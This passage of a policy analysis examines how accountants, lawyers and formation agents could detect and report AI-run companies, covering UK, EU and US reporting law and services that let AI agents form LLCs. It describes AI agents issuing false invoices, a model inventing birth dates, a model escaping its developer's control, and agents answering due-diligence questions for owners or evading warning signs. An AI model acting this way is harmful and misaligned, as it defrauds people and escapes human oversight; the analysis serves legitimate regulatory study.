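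The obvious signs that a client is AI-run are mostly poor ones. A client that answers within seconds at three in the morning, writes flawlessly and never wants to talk on the phone may be AI-run, but an importer who has an AI assistant handle her emails looks the same. These signs also tend to occur together, because one piece of software produces all of them. A firm that counted them as three independent signs would arrive at the table's figure of 3 in 5, even though it had learned little more than that the client uses AI.

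A useful sign has to distinguish a client who uses AI from one whose AI agent makes the decisions. The best one is probably whether any human can explain what the company is doing. Suppose an accountant asks the importer, in conversation, why the company switched suppliers in March. If she runs the business, she can normally answer, even if AI writes her emails. If she can't, the reason may still be innocent, since many owners leave such things to a manager. The accountant can then ask to speak to the manager, but in an AI-run company there may be no human who knows the answer.

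Asking a client to explain the company's decisions works better after the company has been trading for a while. A formation agent usually meets the client before the company has made any decisions, and may never deal with the client again. An accountant who prepares the annual accounts sees a year of purchases and payments and has an ordinary reason to ask about them. A lawyer falls in between, depending on the work. Formation agents, who form the most companies, therefore have the least chance of noticing that an AI agent runs them.

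Evidence from outside the correspondence also helps. FATF describes a financial firm that became suspicious of a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The background in the photographs closely resembled that of a counterfeit document from an earlier, high-risk customer, and the firm concluded that the business was probably fictitious. A real warehouse would give the firm somewhere to visit and perhaps employees to talk to, though it would not prove that a human was in charge, because an AI agent can rent a warehouse.

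Links between clients could reveal a group of AI-run companies that each look normal on their own. Shared devices are one such link, but they also produce false alarms, because some formation agents mainly serve accountants and lawyers, who order companies for many clients from the same office. An agent would need to know which of its customers were intermediaries before it could learn much from a shared device.

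A sign can be useful even if it misses most AI-run clients. For example, one might appear in 20 percent of them but only 1 in 1,000 ordinary clients. Together with AI writing, it would raise the chance that a client is AI-run to about 1 in 21, ten times as high as with the sign that catches 90 percent. But it would miss four out of five AI-run clients, so a firm would want signs of both kinds.

The easiest check may be to ask every client whether an AI agent makes decisions for the company and, if so, who can stop it. Openly AI-run businesses such as Andon Labs' shop would have no reason to lie. Claude Fable 5.2's refusal to invent a birth date in Andon Labs' December test suggests that some AI agents might also answer truthfully even when their owners would rather they didn't. A dishonest client would say no, but investigators would have the false answer on file, and the person who gave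 it could no longer claim that nobody had asked.

### When the firm's own software does the checking

Gatekeepers are starting to use AI for due diligence, which could correct some of the failings that the email experiments exposed. Software can apply the same checks to the fiftieth application of the day as to the first. It can ask every client for the owner's identification and flag a passport that belongs to someone else, and it would probably have queried a company called UBS Group AG Ltd.

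AI could also make closer questioning affordable. A firm that now examines 5 percent of its clients might let an AI system interview all of them about their business plans and pass only the strangest cases to a person. If this cut false alarms from 5 percent of ordinary clients to 1 percent and caught 90 percent of AI-run clients, the chance that a flagged client who writes with AI is AI-run would rise from about 1 in 220 to about 1 in 45. Software can also compare each new client with thousands of old files, as the firm with the photographs did, which no human reviewer could do from memory.

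However, if the firm's software interviews the client in writing, the client's AI agent can answer the questions, probably better than the importer would. The interview would then favour the AI-run company over an honest owner who writes badly. Asking the questions aloud would help only while the firm could be sure that a person was answering. FATF also expects criminals to train AI systems on published lists of warning signs, so any sign that many firms rely on may lose its value.

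Automation also removes people who might have noticed something. A formation platform can already send an application straight to the register. If the platform's software also vetted the customer, and the customer were an AI agent, a company could be formed without any human reading the exchange. The EU's requirement of meaningful human involvement guards against part of this, but it may not achieve much when one person has 50 recommendations to approve in a day.

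FATF wants human experts to stay involved because they catch anomalies that automated systems miss. Whether they do seems to depend on what they are doing, since staff in the experiments who worked through a routine offered companies to people who did not exist. It would be better for software to do the routine checks on everyone, leaving staff time to speak to the few dozen clients a month whose answers do not make sense.

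## Whether a professional would have to report

An accountant who asks the furniture importer why her company switched suppliers might learn that an AI agent makes all the decisions and nobody oversees it. Few professionals would discover this, but an accountant who did would probably have no duty to report it, because reporting duties depend on suspected crime or criminal money, not on who or what gives the instructions.

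### What triggers a report

Under FATF's standard, professionals should report suspected criminal or terrorist funds. The EU's new test, *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), also covers suspected criminal "activities". Under either test, a company's odd way of making decisions matters only as evidence of something criminal.

The British duty is built around a wrongdoer. It comes from section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, in *Part 7 Money Laundering*, which makes it a crime for a professional to stay silent when four conditions hold:

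1. The professional knows or suspects that "another person is engaged in money laundering", or has reasonable grounds to.
2. The information came from work that the anti-money-laundering rules cover.
3. The professional can identify that person or locate the laundered property, or the information may help someone else to do so.
4. The professional does not report as soon as is practicable.

The "reasonable grounds" test also applies to professionals who should have been suspicious but weren't, though a general worry that criminals might want to use AI-run companies would not meet it. MyLawyer's *The secondary money laundering offences* explains that the information has to go beyond speculation that laundering is possible.

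Knowing where the money is can be enough to meet the third condition, even if nobody can identify the client. Lawyers have a defence if they learned the information in privileged circumstances, as do accountants, auditors and tax advisers who belong to a suitable professional body. Formation agents do not have this defence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, though prosecutions had been rare as of 2021 (Kingsley Napley 2021).

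### "Another person" when the wrongdoer is software

In Bottleneck Labs' test, an AI agent sent strangers invoices for work it had never done. Suppose the importer's AI agent does the same, the company receives £12,000, and no human knows until the company's accountant notices. Is "another person" engaged in money laundering?

The company is a person in law, although the AI agent is not. HMRC's *Economic Crime Supervision Handbook* summarises the three main laundering offences as concealing or moving criminal property, getting involved in an arrangement that helps someone else to keep or use it, and acquiring, using or possessing it. The third is relevant here because the company possesses the £12,000.

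It is harder to say whether the £12,000 is "criminal property". Under section 340 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the money must be someone's benefit from conduct that constitutes an offence, and the alleged launderer must know or suspect that it is. The false invoices may not have been an offence, because fraud requires dishonesty and it is doubtful that software can be dishonest in the legal sense. The Act makes it "immaterial" who carried out the conduct, so the thief need not be identified, but the conduct must still be an offence. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what the humans who run it know, and here none of them knew.

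Read literally, then, the Act may leave the accountant with no launderer to report. No court appears to have tested this reading, and it would be a poor reason to stay silent. It also stops applying once any human knows where the money came from. If the importer learns what the invoices were and keeps the money anyway, that may itself be theft, and she would know the money's source.

The accountant also can't usually be sure that no human was involved. Most false invoices are the work of human fraudsters, so finding them probably gives the accountant reasonable grounds to suspect a person. Prosecutors have also made it riskier not to report. According to The Law Society's *Prosecution of 'failure to disclose' offences*, the attorney general at the time the Act was debated said that the offence would only be used where someone had planned or carried out laundering. Pinsent Masons explains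 that the Crown Prosecution Service changed its policy in June 2021 and will now consider charges even without enough evidence to show that laundering was planned or took place.

Professionals could also be liable themselves. Section 328, quoted in the judgment *G & Anor, R. v*, makes it an offence to join an arrangement that one "knows or suspects" helps another person to keep or use criminal property. If an accountant joined such an arrangement, the accountant's own suspicion would meet the knowledge requirement, even if nobody at the company suspected anything. The money would still have to come from an offence. A British professional with such a suspicion can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead, known as a "defence against money laundering".

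The EU's test avoids some of this difficulty because the professional only has to suspect the funds or the activity, without working out who laundered anything. There still has to be a crime, which leaves open whether software can commit one. But the EU protects good-faith reports even if no crime took place, so reporting is the safer choice when the law is this unclear.

### Four clients

The table shows how these rules would apply to four AI-run companies if the professional is doing work the rules cover, such as forming a subsidiary, and did not learn the facts in privileged circumstances. The answers are interpretations of the law, since none of these cases seems to have reached a court.

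| Client | EU (from July 2027) | UK | US | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful earnings | May continue if the checks are complete; no report | Same as the EU | May continue; no report | Whether the checks can be completed |
| Funded by fraud | Must report and hold the transaction | Must report, and needs consent to go ahead | Must not knowingly help; no duty to report | What the professional knows or suspects about the money |
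| False or borrowed identity | Must refuse if the checks fail; must report suspected crime | Must refuse if the checks fail; must report suspected laundering | Must not knowingly help a crime; no duty to report | Whether the professional discovers the deception |
| AI known to have escaped | Must refuse if nobody can show authority to act; must report suspected crime | Must refuse on the same ground; must report suspected laundering | May refuse; no duty to report | Whether anyone has authority to instruct, and whether there is evidence of crime |

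**Lawful earnings.** The importer owns a company that sells real furniture and is run entirely by an AI agent. A European or British formation agent can identify her and ask her to confirm that the AI agent's messages are authorised. If she does, the formation agent may take the company on. If nobody can confirm this, the formation agent has to refuse and consider filing a report, but it must file one only if it suspects a crime.

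A lawyer who suspects no crime is probably not allowed to report a client just because an AI runs it. The EU's protection from liability covers disclosures made under its reporting rules (EUR-Lex). A lawyer who told the intelligence unit only that a client was run by software might not be protected, and might breach professional secrecy. American lawyers have a similar problem, because the American Bar Association's model rule on confidentiality has exceptions, such as preventing death or serious injury, but none for a client being run by an AI.

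Suppose the importer raised €200,000 from investors for a warehouse that doesn't exist, and her AI agent is now spending it. The agent doesn't change a professional's duties, because a human committed the fraud. An EU lawyer who suspects the fraud while forming a subsidiary must report it and hold the transaction. A British lawyer must report it and get consent before helping to move the money. But if the importer consults a lawyer about defending herself against the investors, that lawyer must not report what she says. In the US, a formation agent who knows about the fraud must not handle the money but does not have to tell anyone.

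If the AI agent deceived the investors without her knowledge, the answer is probably the same under EU law, but under British law it depends on the arguments about "another person".

**A false or borrowed identity.** A forged passport means the checks have failed, so European and British professionals must refuse the client. Whether they must also report is less certain. In the EU, the forgery may itself count as the criminal activity that triggers a report, if it is a serious enough offence. In Britain, section 330 requires a suspicion of laundering, and a forged passport is only indirect evidence of that. The evidence is fairly strong with a human client, since few people forge a passport to form an honest company, but weaker with an AI agent. The model that invented birth dates in Andon Labs' December test, for example, had no criminal money to hide. A British formation agent would still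 be wise to report, because it can't tell which kind of client it has.

A borrowed identity is harder to catch because the passport is real and passes the checks. A professional with no reason for doubt may continue. One who discovers that the named owner only lent her name must look again for whoever actually controls the company. The EU requires nominees to disclose whom they act for, but that rule works only if there is a person or company to name. An American formation agent may never have asked for the passport.

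Suppose a developer announces that a copy of its model is running outside its control, and names a company the model is using. That company then asks a lawyer to form a subsidiary. The escape itself is not obviously a crime by anyone. If a person stole the model, or the company's money came from hacked accounts, the ordinary reporting duties apply. But if the model earned the money through honest freelance work, there may be no criminal money to report.

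The duty to refuse is stronger. The lawyer must verify that whoever gives the instructions is authorised to act for the company, which may be impossible to show. If a human director confirms the instructions, the company might formally pass the checks, though the lawyer could still turn it away. An American lawyer could also turn it away, and might be allowed to warn the authorities if serious injury seemed likely. A professional could therefore have no duty to tell anyone about the most dangerous of these four clients. News of the escape might make professionals suspect a crime such as breaking into computers, and the EU's reference to "activities" gives them more room to report it.

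### How often these professions report

A duty to report matters little if professionals rarely file reports. The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, 98 percent of them through the new reporting portal. The table shows how many of the portal reports came from selected sectors, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

| Sector | Reports | Share of all UK reports |
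| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 725,382 | 83.7% |
| Gambling | 7,491 | 0.86% |
| Accountancy | 6,058 | 0.70% |
| Legal | 3,392 | 0.39% |
| Formation agents and similar firms | 176 | 0.02% |

The old system received another five reports from accountants, five from lawyers and none from formation agents. Gambling businesses therefore filed more reports than any of the three professions. Michaud's case showed that lawyers in France filed no reports in 2010.

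British lawyers may be reporting more than before. The number of suspicious activity reports from the legal sector rose by around 40 percent, from 2,419 the year before, according to Property Industry Eye's *Sharp drop in suspicious activity reports sends warning signal to agents*. But the new portal categorises reports differently from the old system, and the National Crime Agency warns against comparing sectors across the two, so some of the rise may come from the change in categories.

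An innocent explanation for the low shares is that a bank sees millions of payments, while a solicitor may handle a few dozen transactions a year, so banks should file far more reports. *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), from the IPA, a body for insolvency practitioners, describes accountants' small share as in line with expectations. But Paley's *SAR struck* calls "professional enablers" glaringly underrepresented.

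Privilege explains some of the gap for lawyers. Solicitors also seem to report mostly when they need protection. Of the 2,189 reports they filed through the portal, 1,286, or 59 percent, asked for consent to proceed, compared with about 7 percent across all sectors. A solicitor whose client's deal looks legitimate does not have that reason to report.

Poor detection probably matters too. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales found that almost one in three firms it inspected in the year to April 2025 broke anti-money-laundering rules, according to Solicitor News' *One in three law firms failing anti-money laundering checks*. Inspectors may have picked the firms that worried them most, so the rate for all firms could be lower.

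Formation agents as a category filed 176 reports in a year, though a single large online agent can form 12,000 companies. The true number of reports is somewhat higher, because reporters choose their own category and many lawyers and accountants also form companies. Neither low risk nor legal privilege convincingly explains so few reports, since formation agents sell a standard tool of launderers and have no privilege. The low figure also fits the results of the email experiments.

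### Does reporting work?

Some critics think the whole system achieves almost nothing. The best known is Ronald Pol, who asked in a 2020 paper whether anti-money-laundering policy was the world's least effective policy experiment. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimates that the authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal money each year, or 0.1 percent, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount intercepted.

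Pol's abstract, which Climateer Invest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021) reproduces, concedes that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But other estimates are not much higher. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite estimates of 0.2 percent from the United Nations and 1.1 percent from Europol, the EU's police agency. Even if Pol's estimate were ten times too low, about 99 percent of criminal money would still get through.

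The interception rate is a flawed measure, however, because estimates of the total amount of criminal money are largely guesswork. The rate also doesn't account for deterrence. If the rules stopped most criminals from using banks and lawyers at all, there would be little left to seize, and the rate could be low even though the rules were working.

The better defence of reporting is that investigators use the reports. Judge and Kashyap describe a US government survey of staff at six federal agencies, covering 2015 to 2018, in which 72 percent of respondents had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in existing cases. Over three years, more than 83 percent of the criminal tax investigations that the US tax authority recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in such a report. This does not show that the reports started those cases, because the Act also produces routine reports of large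 cash payments, and with so many filings a suspect may appear in one by chance. The UK's intelligence unit (UKFIU) credits reports with helping to identify murder suspects, people traffickers and missing people in its *SARs booklet March 2026* (2026). Consent requests also led to suspects being denied a record £382.6 million in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

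More reports would not necessarily help. American businesses filed 280,000 suspicious activity reports in 2002 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap cite limited evidence that such volumes may now be counterproductive, though better software could change that.

Both sides seem partly right, because reporting is bad at stopping illicit money but fairly good at giving investigators useful information once they have a name. The second use matters more for AI-run companies. A report on such a company might achieve nothing when the accountant files it but be valuable two years later, when a police officer searches for the director's name.

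### What an intelligence unit could do with it

If the accountant still reports that the client seems to be run by an AI with no human in charge, the intelligence unit could start by searching its records for the same directors, addresses and bank accounts. If one nominal director appeared in forty reports, the unit would have found a group of companies that no single professional could see.

An EU unit could then do more than demand files from gatekeepers. *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024) also provides for suspending transactions, ordering a business to monitor an account, sending alerts to gatekeepers and exchanging information with units abroad. An alert might be the most useful of these, because it could show thousands of formation agents what an AI-run client had looked like in a real case.

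Most of these tools exist to fight crime, though, and a report that alleges no crime gives the unit little basis for using them. The unit must pass its findings to other authorities where there are grounds to suspect laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing, according to text that Better Regulation reproduces. An AI agent running a lawful furniture company gives no such grounds. The unit might file the report and take no further action, even if an AI safety agency or the model's developer would have wanted to know.

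Two inexpensive changes would make the reports that professionals already file about AI-run companies easier to find, though neither would create a duty to report. The National Crime Agency already asks professionals to put set codes in reports about known criminal patterns so that analysts can find them together, and it could add a code for clients that appear to be AI-run. In the EU, Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026) describes AMLA's July 2026 consultation on a common format for reports. That format could include a box for cases where no human seems to make the decisions.

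Legislators could create that duty, but a broad one would produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of a million new clients, two signs together flagged about 20,000, nearly all of them ordinary. If professionals had to report them all, they would file twice as many reports as British lawyers, accountants and formation agents now file in total. A narrower duty would be more practical. Professionals could first ask who can stop the AI agent, and report only the clients that cannot produce such a person.

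## Whether an AI-run company needs a professional at all

A duty to report AI-run clients only helps if those clients have to use a professional, and in many places they don't. The furniture importer could form a British company herself on a government website. In Delaware she could file the papers herself and would only have to hire a registered agent. In Germany she would need a notary. But all three require a human's name, which may be a bigger obstacle to an AI agent than the need for a professional.

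### Filing in an American state

Delaware requires little information to form an LLC. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the certificate that creates an LLC must contain the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. An "authorized person" signs the certificate, and the instructions to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Certificate of Formation* require that person's name to appear legibly under the signature. The founders don't have to list owners or managers.

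The signature on the certificate is weak evidence of a human founder. It can be electronic, and a person may sign through an agent without proving the agent's authority to the state. The signer affirms under penalty of perjury that the certificate is true, but it contains few facts anyone would want to lie about.

The registered agent learns slightly more. Every Delaware company must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human who can receive its messages, according to Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This can be an ordinary employee, who may not know who runs the company. Registered agents also have some duties under state law to verify customers' identities, set out in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Registered Agent Customer Entity Verification Requirements*.

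The federal tax authority, the IRS, is stricter about naming a human. A company needs a federal tax number, called an EIN, to hire employees, and banks usually ask for one. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, the application must give the name and personal tax number of a "responsible party", a human who owns or controls the company and directly or indirectly manages its money. Nominees with little or no control over the company's assets cannot apply for an EIN. Until May 2019, a company could name another company as its responsible party, according to Foster Garvey (2019).

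On paper, this test is harder for a figurehead to pass than FATF's test for a beneficial owner, because the responsible party has to manage the company's money as well as own or control the company. The importer would probably still qualify after handing her company to an AI agent, since she could take back the bank account at any time. Someone who had only lent her name would not qualify, but the two applications would look the same. IRS staff who take applications by phone must end the call if someone seems to be coaching the caller, but coaching wouldn't show on an online form.

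The state filing also comes first, so an American company can exist before anyone has given the IRS a name.

### The British register and the German notary

The UK's register, Companies House, used to accept almost any name, so its records came to list a "Mr Jesus Christ" as an owner. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the directors of a new company have had to verify their identities before it can be registered since 18 November 2025. People who own more than 25 percent of a company, or control it in another way, must also verify theirs. Existing directors had a year to do so.

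A founder can verify their identity online by matching a passport or driving licence to their face. An "authorised corporate service provider", an agent registered with Companies House and under anti-money-laundering supervision, can also verify the founder. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director.

The UK therefore requires a human to be involved but makes using a professional optional. This should keep out invented directors, but not real directors who, like the importer, leave the decisions to an AI agent. A founder who files directly also avoids a formation agent's questions about the business. The only information about the business they must give the register is an industry code and a statement that the company's purpose is lawful.

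The founders of a GmbH, the usual German limited company, must appear before a notary, who identifies them, reads the founding deed aloud and makes sure they understand it. Since August 2022 they have been able to appear by video, identifying themselves with an electronic identity document and the photograph stored on its chip. A founder who sends a representative must give that person a notarised power of attorney. The managing director must be human. A buyer of shares in a GmbH also has to go to a notary, whereas the owner of an American LLC can usually sell it by private contract. Italy and Spain also use notaries for company formation.

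The German procedure would be the hardest of the three for an AI agent acting alone, but a founder who plans to hand the company to an agent only has to attend a short appointment. The notary can confirm that the importer understands the deed, but cannot confirm that she will still be making the company's decisions a year later.

| | Professional needed | Human whom the law requires | Who checks that person's identity |
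| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware LLC | A registered agent, if the founder has no Delaware address | A contact person, and a responsible party for the tax number | The registered agent under state rules, and later the bank |
| UK limited company | None | A director | The register or an authorised agent, before formation |
| German GmbH | A notary | A managing director | The notary, before formation |

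The European Union is moving towards faster company formation. Member states must already let founders form limited companies entirely online, and may require them to attend in person only in individual cases, such as suspected identity fraud. In 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide company form, EU Inc., which founders could register online within 48 hours. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree on the text before founders can use the new form. For AI-run companies, it matters whether a professional would still speak to the founder, because electronic identification can replace a notary's passport check but not that conversation.

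### What Manfred did

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews. Manfred had reportedly also obtained an EIN and a bank account. In *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, da Costa quotes the developer Justice Conder's claim that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this autonomously before.

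Manfred may well have filled in the forms, but it is much less likely that no human was involved. The Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute an LLC's founding document, and the IRS requires a human with a personal tax number.

Accounts conflict over who signed. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* states that no human signed the founding documents, but concedes that the tax application must have either named a human or been inaccurate. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* reports that Conder signed as "legal guarantor" and would answer for the company's debts. Both sources are blogs, and neither reproduces the documents. Ohio's rule on founding documents does not mention a guarantor, so the word might refer to the bank account or to a private promise.

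Conder is therefore the most likely human behind Aineko LLC, but these accounts do not prove it. Conder also built Manfred and can presumably switch it off. If so, a gatekeeper who asked who could switch Manfred off would find someone in charge.

### Companies that form companies for AI agents

Within weeks of Manfred's announcement, several businesses were offering to let any customer's AI agent form a company. Their announcements show more clearly than Manfred's story where a human is still needed.

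Meow, a business banking service, launched its version of company formation by AI agents on 28 May. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) promised that an agent could form a company in any US state and open its bank account in the same conversation. By default, the agent cannot move money without the customer's permission.

In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a post on Meow's blog, Crawford (2026) describes using the service. Claude asked what type of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. Crawford then used a phone to prove their identity to a separate identity-checking company with a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Crawford calls this "the only human-touch step". Claude filed the Delaware certificate, applied for the EIN and prepared the bank application.

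The bank still carried out its own compliance review, but Claude answered the questions about where the money came from, based on what Crawford had told it. Those answers are part of due diligence, and if an AI agent filled a gap with a plausible guess, the bank might not notice.

Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* is more cautious, saying that fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet" and that agents can do about 80 percent of the thinking. That page may be older than the launch.

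Naïve, which sells infrastructure for AI agents, requires humans at two steps when an agent forms a company. According to Naïve's *Introducing /formation*, every founder must pass an identity check before the agent can submit anything, and the person operating the agent then pays $249 on a checkout page. After that, the agent can send the filing to doola, a formation company.

doola (2026) opened its service to AI agents in June, and advertised that customers needed neither US residency nor a Social Security number. In August, doola (2026) called its arrangement with Naïve its first partnership in which an agent forms the company instead of the founder. The user describes the business, and the agent collects the details and sends them to doola, which handles the state filing, the registered agent and the EIN. Neither announcement mentions an identity check, so this step seems to happen at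 Naïve.

These services still involve a gatekeeper, because doola is a formation agent, even though some of its customers' instructions now arrive through AI agents. American anti-money-laundering law doesn't require formation agents to identify their customers. Naïve and Meow probably check identities mainly because of demands from banks and the IRS and because the firms themselves are cautious, so a competitor might check less.

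Meow and Naïve also encourage customers to form many companies. Naïve suggests "a fleet of single-purpose LLCs", one for each business an agent runs. An ordinary reason to do this is to keep one venture's debts away from the others. But one verified human could then be the named owner of fifty companies, more than anyone could realistically supervise. The formation service is well placed to notice this because it would have the files for all fifty.

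### Delaware's "human touches"

In the summer of 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate governance policies (Government Technology, *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*). Less than a year later, Crawford reported that Claude had filed the papers for a Delaware LLC.

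Patibanda-Sanchez was still partly right. None of the services describes forming a company with no human behind it, and Naïve says a verified human or entity must be behind the filing. But the IRS, the bank and the services themselves required most of the human steps. Delaware law adds little more than a signature, a contact person and whatever the registered agent checks.

Patibanda-Sanchez also asked the commission whether Delaware should let an AI agent form an LLC, and has since promoted the draft bill for companies managed by AI. In practice, a selfie and four answers were enough to form an LLC, and providing them does not commit anyone to supervising the company.

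### When an established company meets a professional

A company that avoids professionals at formation may still need them later. How soon depends on what it does and how large it becomes.

A company doesn't necessarily need an accountant for its accounts and tax. A British company must file accounts every year, but its directors may prepare them themselves. A Delaware LLC doesn't file accounts with the state. Both may have to file tax returns, which they can also do without help. Many owners still pay an accountant, who then sees a year of the company's decisions.

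That work is becoming automated too. doola sells bookkeeping and tax filing along with company formation, and plans to build both into Naïve's platform. An AI agent could then order accounts from the firm that formed its company. The firm would have the records, but its employees might never read them.

An audit is much harder to complete without a human. International auditing standards require the auditor to ask a company's management about fraud and to obtain a signed letter in which management takes responsibility for the accounts. Without that letter, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. A figurehead could sign the letter but would find it harder to answer questions about how the company controls its spending and who approved an unusual payment.

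Few companies need an audit, however. In the UK, a company must generally have one once it exceeds two of three limits: £15 million in turnover, £7.5 million in assets and 50 employees. Germany uses the same figures in euros. Private American companies are generally not legally required to have an audit, though lenders and investors often insist on one.

The importer's company expected to sell €400,000 of furniture in its first year. Its sales would take fourteen years to pass the €15 million limit if they grew by 30 percent a year, and six years if they doubled annually. Even then, the company would have to exceed one of the other limits. An AI-run company might have few employees, and if it held a large sum of money without trading, it would exceed only the limit on assets. The audit requirement therefore tends to cover large trading businesses and can miss companies that have large assets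 but don't trade.

Property purchases involve professionals at lower values. Land sales in Germany need a notary, and buyers in England normally use a solicitor or licensed conveyancer, particularly if they borrow. FATF also expects estate agents to check both the buyer and the seller, so a company that buys a warehouse may face questions from the seller's agent as well as its own lawyer. But a company can rent its warehouse and computers for years without buying property.

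Many contracts don't require a lawyer. In July, ClawBank announced that two of its incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo, according to Unchained. Conder said the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. For a large contract, the other party would probably hire a lawyer. But that lawyer's due diligence duties concern their own client, so any questions about the AI-run company would be commercial, such as whether it can pay.

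A dispute, however, may force the company to hire a lawyer. American federal courts do not let a company represent itself, and German regional courts also require a lawyer. If the importer's heaters damage a customer's shop and the customer sues, the importer's company must hire a lawyer or risk losing by default.

But litigation is also the work in which lawyers have the fewest anti-money-laundering duties, and the company's lawyer would probably have to keep secret that no human was in charge. The customer's lawyer may be the better check. In an American federal lawsuit, one side can require a company on the other side to choose someone to testify for it about its decisions. If nobody can explain those decisions, that may come out in open court.

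### Formation or later contact

Professionals who deal with a company later in its life are more likely to recognise that an AI agent runs it, but many companies never use them. A company that exists for six months, or stays small, may close without ever using an accountant or a lawyer. The problem is worse in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of thousands of cooperating companies, because the group could become rich while most of its members stayed small. An AI agent may also have had years to earn and spend money before an auditor examines the company.

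Every company has to be formed, so a check at formation reaches all of them. It comes too early to show who will make the company's decisions, but it can establish that the named founder exists and has agreed to be named. A company register can run this check even when the founder never hires a professional, and the UK's register now does.

A professional is not always needed to ask later who controls the company, either. British companies must confirm their details to the register once a year. If the annual form also asked whether an AI agent managed the company and which human could stop it, it would cover companies too small for an audit. Some owners would lie, as they could to a formation agent. But an owner who had stopped paying attention would have to name someone every year, and might wonder whether that person could stop the agent.
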